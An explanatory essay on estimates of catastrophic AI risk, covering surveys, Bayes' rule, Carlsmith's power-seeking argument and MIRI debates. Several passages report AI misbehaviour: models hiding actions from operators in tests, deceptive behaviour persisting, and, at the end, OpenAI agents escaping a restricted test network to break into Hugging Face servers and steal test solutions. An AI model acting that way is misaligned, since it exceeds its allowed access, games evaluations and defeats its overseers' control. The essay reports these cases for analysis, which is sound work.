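# Revising beliefs about AI risk: evidence, group identity and the lowering of credences

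## Credences about AI risk and the communities that hold them

Many people who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) have an estimate of how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They usually state this estimate, informally called p(doom), as a percentage. Published figures range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. New experiments, incidents and arguments appear every month, so people have frequent opportunities to revise their estimates down or up. Many formed their estimates among friends, colleagues or funders who think alike, and no one can yet check an estimate against the outcome.

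The subject reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), echoed Coxon's concern and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times used the figure in its headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger gave the figure as his personal view and added that the risk from today's models remains low.

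### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. It depends on the person's information and assumptions, so two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either having miscalculated.

For revising a credence, odds are handier than percentages. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 20% leaves 80% for the negation, which makes odds of 1 to 4; 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. The other quantity needed is the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory that links the two, then takes a short form:

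new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads that a company's AI system hid its actions from its operators. The person judges such a report twice as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not, so the odds double to 1 to 2 and the credence rises to 33%. If the person had judged the report half as probable instead, the odds would have halved to 1 to 8 and the credence would have fallen to 11%. Evidence that is equally probable in both worlds does not change the credence, however striking it is.

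### The events behind p(doom)

The rule applies to a definite claim, but p(doom) can refer to several. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) presents these three estimates together and notes that they rest on different assumptions. In the same week, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, which people could survive.

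A condition like Williams's can make a large difference to a credence. Someone might give extinction a 70% chance if nobody slows AI development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and think the two cases equally likely. Their overall credence would then be the average, 40%. A listener who compared the 70% with a colleague's overall credence of 40% could mistake the difference for a disagreement.

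Surveys vary just as much in the outcomes they ask about. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at machine-learning conferences since 2016, asks about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but have no say in what happens. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, considers whether AI will directly cause the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold. In that study, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but "catastrophic" meant something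 like a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The headline "Experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe" would be fair for both that study and Hubinger's post, even though the two have little in common.

Some of these events include others. Extinction within a decade cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100, which cannot be more probable than extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The same person can therefore consistently assign the three events probabilities of 3%, 10% and 20%. Other pairs, such as the events in the AI Impacts question and the panel's question, only overlap. Disempowerment without mass death counts only in the AI Impacts question, while a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity and from which the rest recover counts only in the panel's.

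### Estimates in 2026

The panel answered its catastrophe question between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results under two scenarios. In the slow one AI is still no more than a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of the catastrophe was:

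| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both columns show probabilities that are conditional on a scenario for AI progress. To reach an unconditional p(doom), a panelist would also have to estimate how likely each scenario is, including those in between, and much of the disagreement about AI risk may be about those estimates. If progress is rapid, the experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI.

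The latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, produced higher figures for its broader event, extinction or similar disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives the researchers' median estimate as 10% and their mean as 18.3%. The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers; 26% said at least 25%.

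The median doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the latest round. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as 16.2% for 2023, rose far less. Two details make the doubling look smaller still. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of three wordings of the question, and one wording had already produced a median of 10% in 2023. In the latest round, 51% of respondents across the three wordings gave 10% or more, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had given a lower answer.

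It is debatable how well the sample represents the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard from about 10% of them, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. People who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts addresses this concern in its *FAQ* on the 2023 round, where it says that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence against such a bias in 2023, and the method has changed little since. It does not show that the guesses are accurate, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, a long time in this field.

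Individual estimates differ much more than the medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a list compiled from secondary sources, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99.9%; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), above 95%; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, at 20%; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%; and Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, below 0.01%. Yampolskiy's odds are about ten million times LeCun's. Moving from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's by Bayes' rule would require more than 23 independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.

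Such lists deserve some caution. Yampolskiy appears elsewhere at 99%, which is a small difference in percentage points but a tenfold difference in odds. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky rejects giving a percentage, and his published claim is conditional: everyone dies if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom the list puts at 10–20%, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

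### The groups

The highest estimates come mostly from the AI safety community, the overlapping networks of researchers, funders, forums and campaigners that work on catastrophic risk from AI. This community draws on two older movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning under uncertainty whose members habitually put numbers on their beliefs. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, effective altruism aims to use resources to benefit human lives as much as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Opinion inside these networks varies widely. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, still calls extinction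 the most likely outcome.

Whether a credence seems moderate depends on the group. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, survey organizers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The median among researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, and also to a change in the wording and the two years or more between the surveys. A credence of 20% would have seemed low to that audience, though it was four times the researchers' median.

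Machine-learning researchers are the largest group that surveys have reached, and many of them give the question little attention. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch off a system that misbehaves, and considered talk of catastrophe overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and thought that drives toward self-preservation emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms, which Field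 takes as a sign that unfamiliarity makes people more skeptical. But the same pattern would appear if people who already find the risk plausible go on to read about it, and the survey cannot distinguish the two explanations. The safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts.

Staff of the AI companies have become the most widely heard group. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as putting the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams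 are overrepresented. The AI Impacts survey underrepresents staff of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. It is therefore hard to know what a typical employee of these companies believes.

Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for a record of accurate short-range predictions. They usually estimate a far lower risk of extinction than people who specialize in that risk do. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and another in which a group of skeptics gave an estimate of 0.1% and a group of concerned participants gave 25%.

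Critics of the case for catastrophic risk do not form a community in the same sense, and they object to different things. Some doubt the mechanism. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that an automated attempt to make a lethal virus would more likely fail, because one misplaced step ruins the whole attempt. Others, cited in *Scientific American*, think speculation about the far future draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the predictions cannot be proved or disproved, which is a reason not to give any number, high or low. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same split when it asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According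 to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

### Why experience corrects the estimate so slowly

People can't check their p(doom) against repeated outcomes as weather forecasters can. A forecaster who says "20% chance of rain" too often finds out within weeks, but extinction happens at most once, and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The lack of feedback would remain even for someone with no colleagues to please.

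The absence of an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If someone gives a 10% chance to extinction within ten years, spread evenly at 1% per year, a quiet first year should lower their credence only slightly. Such a year had a 90% probability if extinction is due within the decade and 100% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. The odds of extinction fall from 1:9 to 1:10, and the credence falls to 9.1%. Someone who expects danger only from systems built late in the decade should hardly change their credence at all. Even ten quiet years would be weak evidence for one person's forecast over another's. A forecaster who said 10% gave survival a 90% chance and one who said 50% gave it a 50% chance, so survival would favor the first forecast by a factor of only 1.8.

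Lohn traces the difficulty to the kind of uncertainty involved. He imagines a die with only three faces seen so far, one with a star and two blank. Part of the uncertainty about the next roll is randomness, and the rest is ignorance of the other three faces. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide statistics, so randomness can dominate the uncertainty about them. With catastrophic AI risk, ignorance dominates, and a single percentage does not show how much there is. Lohn therefore splits an expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to one. A view of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 yields a probability of 25%. So does a view of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, whose holder has almost no evidence. An informative experiment should change the second person's estimate a lot and the first person's only a little, even though both started with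 the same p(doom).

Informative experiments are scarce because much of the case for AI risk concerns systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and the risk from future ones grave, so good behavior in a current model affects his estimate of future risk only if combined with an argument about how future models will resemble current ones. The same is true of bad behavior. Lohn mentions evidence that models that behave deceptively continue to do so 85% of the time, but points out that this does not show when a model would start or how society would respond.

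Smaller disasters would happen sooner, but they may not show which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the general public. Since superforecasters consider such an event at least as likely as experts do, its occurrence would hardly favor either side. The panelists disagreed about what would follow, with some expecting such disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could reach a tenth of humanity.

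## Stating the belief so that evidence can bear on it

Evidence cannot yet count for or against a statement like "I am worried about AI" or "I am not worried about AI". To be revisable, either view needs to specify an event, the period in which it might happen, a probability, the reasons for that probability and the date of the estimate. A concerned person might write: "In October 2026 I give a 10% probability to AI causing human extinction before 2100, mainly because I expect companies to deploy systems they cannot control." A skeptical colleague might write 1% for the same event and period, "mainly because I expect failures to stay small enough for people to correct". Both can now see that a record of how companies handle their early failures would bear on their estimates.

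Words such as "serious" or "unlikely" make a belief hard to test against evidence, because a "serious risk" can mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked outside experts to review a report on the subject. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* requested numbers even for loosely worded claims and told reviewers that rough probabilities were preferable to words like "plausible".

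### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) remains the best-known attempt to break a p(doom) estimate into steps. Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems by 2070 with permanent and disastrous results. He restricted the question to systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

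The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
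| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

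Suppose new experiments persuade a reader that controlling such systems is easier than Carlsmith thought, and the reader lowers premise 3 from 40% to 20%. The total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect, because the total is a product. Premises 4 to 6 keep their probabilities unless the experiments also bear on them, because each already assumes that premise 3 is true.

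Carlsmith was unsure of the result. Low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the six premises, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would have doubled the total, and so would raising premise 3 by the same amount, but the two changes would call for different evidence.

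Smaller claims are also easier to investigate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a list of similar claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge, but they cannot test the claim "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070".

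### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low, and he partly blamed the method. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares points out that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step of an argument. If they put every step near 50%, an argument with *n* steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%, and six give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps. People in his circle call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

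Two further points support the objection. If the first few steps of a forecast come true, the forecaster was probably right about some underlying cause, so the probabilities of the later steps should rise towards 100%. People who consider each step separately tend to miss this. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. A laboratory might deploy a dangerous system by accident, without finding it attractive, and the resulting catastrophe would fall outside premise 3. Carlsmith accepted the second point in the report, where he called his figure a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

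Restating the argument as one for survival does not remove the problem. Carlsmith had included such a version, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but in it humanity survives if any one premise fails. Soares replied with an argument in which survival requires all of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as an illustration rather than his own view, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that asking how people might avoid catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely, biases estimates of the risk downwards.

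Carlsmith's main reply was that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Anyone who predicts that a man will win the lottery and then be killed by a shark and a lightning bolt at the same moment ought to multiply probabilities. The skill is in splitting a claim where it naturally divides and making any common cause a separate premise. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since people might get through with less time or a less competent research culture. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things must be true at once.

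Splitting the argument into more premises seems to lower the final estimate, but by too little to explain the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares gave the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises in the longer version multiply to 69%, eight points lower. Carlsmith got 5% with the same three premises, 72 points below Soares's 77%. Carlsmith's own results for the two versions agree, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement doesn't test the method.

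A better test came from Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters. It had them review the report and give a probability for each premise, first alone and then as a team. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final medians, from May 2023, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, yet the group's median for the whole chain was 1%. Medians need not multiply exactly, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is in the direction Soares predicted.

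The superforecasters' overall probability was a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they were more pessimistic than he was on each of the first three premises, which they jointly put at 42% against his 21%. Their overall figure was lower because they thought it less likely that failures would do great damage, that the damage would grow into disempowerment, and that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Someone who saw only a single p(doom) from each might wrongly conclude that the superforecasters doubted powerful AI would arrive or thought it easy to control.

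### How the form of a question changes the answer

The answer format can also change the probability people give. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they instead completed the phrase "1 in …", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike to guide them, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. A researcher at the institute has attributed the gap to the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities rather than to the effects of phrasing in general. Either way, many people evidently have no settled number in mind until a question gives them a scale. Someone who writes "5%" can check that estimate by asking whether "1 in 20" still seems right.

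Wording can matter even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. In its survey, AI Impacts was surprised to find that researchers gave different answers about when machines would be able to do all human "tasks" and all human "occupations", although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

A dispute arose in late 2025 over the meaning of a survey result about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 to its expert panel, and it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader noticed that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. The panel had forecast a share of votes, which can differ from the probability of the scenario. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55%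 of the vote may be far more than 55% confident that the candidate will win.

A panelist's credence in rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of colleagues they should expect to report it. If a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to recognize it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it doesn't, the panelist should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. With the same assumptions about colleagues, a panelist who answered 23% would have a credence of only about 4%. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others may have done so too, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

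The institute chose this unusual form because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but votes can be counted and the forecasts scored against them. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics would have preferred to ask panelists for their own probabilities first and then about the vote.

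A separate objection was that even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less had no lower option. The researchers replied that "best match" covers slower progress as well, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Respondents who expected less could therefore still give a valid answer, but having this scenario as the lowest option may still have shifted answers towards faster progress.

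### Beliefs that need separate revisions

In conversation, people often revise four beliefs together: when powerful AI will arrive, whether people can align it, whether society will respond well to trouble, and what one should do. Carlsmith's premises show how loosely the first three are connected. If rapid progress convinces a reader that APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070, premise 1 goes from 65% to 100%, and the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. A reader who goes from 5% to 30% on the same news has also changed some other belief and should say which.

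There may be a good reason for such a leap. Soares told Carlsmith he would be much more hopeful if human-level AI came after 2070, because researchers would have more time to prepare. That argument connects the date to the difficulty of alignment, so it belongs under premise 3, where others can examine it. Carlsmith thought the difficulty of alignment was largely unrelated to timing and to the quality of society's response. If so, a good result in alignment research is little reason to expect wiser governments.

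The two men also disagreed about society's response, and on this question they cited historical examples. Soares took the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning about biological risks and predicted that governments would not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed out that people reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. These examples are evidence about whether people would correct a dangerous failure in time, but not about how hard it is to build an AI system that does what its developers intend.

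Premise 6 needs separate treatment because much of it is a value judgment. The superforecasters gave it 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%, partly because they disagree about how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from humans permanently. Carlsmith considers that largely an ethical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters, and an experiment on current models is unlikely to settle it.

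How a person should act depends on more than the probability they assign to a risk. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by two percentage points for someone who starts at 20% and by half a point for someone who starts at 5%. Both might think the measure worth adopting, and both might reject one that achieves nothing. A person can therefore lower a credence a great deal and keep the same job or support the same policy, or change plans without changing the credence.

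### A published estimate that others can check

In June 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published a personal p(doom) of 2.76% and the steps that led to it. The contributor gave probabilities for nearly all of a list of eleven claims, most of which would block the path to catastrophe if true. These included a 15% chance that no AI will outperform humans at all significant cognitive tasks by 2040, a 50% chance that the most powerful AI will not try to take over, and a 20% chance that aligning superhuman AI is a tractable problem. The result was a baseline of 30.63%.

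The baseline was then multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters see little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials behave as if there were none. The result was 2.76%.

The last step contains an error that any reader can find. The contributor calls the adjustments Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), which multiply odds, not probabilities. A baseline of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 gives odds of 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

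The inputs matter more. The factor of 0.2 is based on an average of 0.12% from a study that sought out forecasters skeptical of AI risk, so that average does not represent superforecasters in general. Other superforecasters also give low numbers, which supports the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Without that factor, the estimate would be 17%. Commenters objected to the factor of 0.6 from the start. One, a government official, advised dropping it because officials know much less than the contributor supposed. Another quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, who had called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". The factor has looked even weaker since Hubinger and other company researchers spoke out in September 2026.

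The claim is also imprecise. The contributor uses 2040 first as the deadline for human-level AI and then, in the conclusion, as the deadline for doom, although a catastrophe could come years after the technology. Commenters disagreed about whether "doom" meant only extinction or also a permanent loss of power. The contributor had expected an answer between 1% and 5%, got one in the middle of that range, and warned readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. The contributor also said that several of the probabilities were guesses based on "vibes". Even so, the full calculation is much more useful than the 2.76% alone, because a critic can change one number and see how the result changes.

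### A template for a written belief

A written record needs little more than a page. It should contain an estimate of the probability of the whole claim, made before multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and the product of those probabilities. If the two figures differ, the writer has to decide which to trust and why. To keep ignorance visible, as Lohn recommends, the writer should list the evidence for and against the event separately and add a line for what is not known. The writer should also name at least one crux (a question whose answer would change the credence) and state how large the change would be. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

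| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 October 2026 |
| Event and period | By the end of 2050, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Direct estimate | 10% |
| Steps | Sufficiently powerful AI exists in time (80%) × developers lose control of some of it (30%) × the damage reaches this scale (25%) = 6% |
| Other routes | About 1% |
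| Credence | 8%, or about 1 in 12; anything from 3% to 20% seems defensible |
| Evidence for | Models have hidden their actions from operators in tests |
| Evidence against | People have so far contained the failures of deployed systems |
| Not known | Whether future models will resemble current ones; how governments would react |
| Crux | If independent evaluators can reliably detect hidden aims by the end of 2028, the second step falls to 15% and the product to 3% |
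| Action, with its own reasons | Support outside testing of new models, which seems worth its cost at 3% as well as at 8% |

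## Working out how far a piece of evidence should move the estimate

Once a person has written down a credence, Bayes' rule gives the size of any revision, provided they can judge the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. They have to estimate the two probabilities behind that ratio. The probabilities used below are illustrative, as is the starting credence of 20%. Trying several pairs of numbers shows which judgments a revision depends on.

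### No catastrophe so far

People have warned of an AI catastrophe for about two decades, and none has happened. If the chance of reaching the present safely was 95% on the worried view and 99.9% on the opposing view, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and a 20% credence in the worried view falls only to about 19%.

The same quiet years are much stronger evidence against a view that predicted early disaster. If the worried view implied only a 30% chance of getting this far safely, the ratio would be about 0.3 and the credence would fall from 20% to 7%. Two people who both say 20% today may therefore need to revise by very different amounts, depending on when they expected disaster.

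In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a LessWrong contributor argues that the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in 2025, with disaster still seeming imminent. One reader replied that most people with fairly short timelines think the most likely period is roughly 2032 to 2037, and that few expect anything terrible by 2028. This reader thinks a better test is whether AI progress slows once companies can no longer speed it up simply by spending more.

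The reply is right about survival, but it does not justify naming 2027 and then, in 2028, naming 2031 without becoming less confident. The contributor also foresaw that a widely read warning, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, might change what people do and so prevent the outcome it describes. Its supporters could then count a quiet year as a success. The contributor therefore wanted people to work out beforehand which observations would distinguish a warning that worked from one that was mistaken.

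### Language models that grasp human values

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner, whose mother is inside a burning building, asks the device to get her as far as possible from the building's center. The device blows up the building, throwing her body high into the air. No human rescuer would consider that plan, but the request did not rule it out. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie granting it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgment.

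By 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could usually tell what people meant by an ordinary request. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore think alignment is easier than they had previously thought.

Barnett separates specifying human values from getting an AI to care about them. Specifying them means producing a function people can consult that distinguishes good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person does. He cites MIRI texts that describe this as hard in itself. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture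 of AI. But GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and generally does what its users intend, so Barnett infers that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested.

His argument depends on people being able to ask GPT-4 a question and read its answer, whereas an AI that merely understands human values might lie or stay silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that MIRI believed a superintelligent AI would fail to understand them.

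MIRI's writers replied that they had never doubted an AI's ability to understand values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his story denying that it had predicted otherwise. He wrote that the story is about how much information human values contain, which matters because developers would have to get all of it into an AI's goals. In the discussion of Barnett's article, he compared progress in understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but do nothing about the main obstacle. Soares added that a system can answer moral dilemmas as well as a person without having singled out goals that would remain safe if a far more powerful system pursued them.

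The old documents support part of each account. Barnett quotes a 2017 research agenda in which MIRI says that a system that can work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because developers must also build it to pursue them. MIRI drew this distinction before GPT-4 existed. In the same passage, MIRI calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, and suggests having systems learn them from data instead. So MIRI presented specification as a difficulty, but also named the kind of solution that later worked fairly well. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be this good at language so early, and called this an update to some of their models.

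How far GPT-4's success should move someone with a 20% credence in the worried view depends on how likely each view made that success. Suppose that before 2023 there was a 90% chance on the worried view that language models would learn to grasp and follow ordinary intentions, and a 95% chance on the opposing view. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.95, and the credence falls to 19%. With chances of 40% and 80%, the ratio is 0.5 and the credence falls to 11%. Much of the dispute is about which pair of numbers describes what MIRI believed. For other people, the size of the update depends on what they themselves believed, and why.

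One way to do this is to divide the 20% among the routes to catastrophe. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* reasons this way about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did much to popularize concern about AI. Bostrom imagined a programmer who gives an AI a formal criterion of success, which the AI satisfies in some disastrous way. Programmers now describe what they want in plain language, and the models mostly respond sensibly. The essay concludes that very high estimates formed when Bostrom's picture dominated should come down, though it allows that models may have hidden goals or escape control in other ways.

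Suppose a person's credence in catastrophe is 20%, with 5 percentage points resting on a misstated goal and 15 on other routes. If language models make the misstated-goal route a fifth as probable as before, its 5 points shrink to 1. The likelihood ratio for catastrophe as a whole is then (1 + 15) ÷ 20, or 0.8, and the credence falls to 17%. If the whole 20% had rested on misstated goals, it would fall to 5%.

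Barnett also said he did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any similar task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was a difficult case for that forecast. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted network and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. The damage the companies disclosed at the time was limited.

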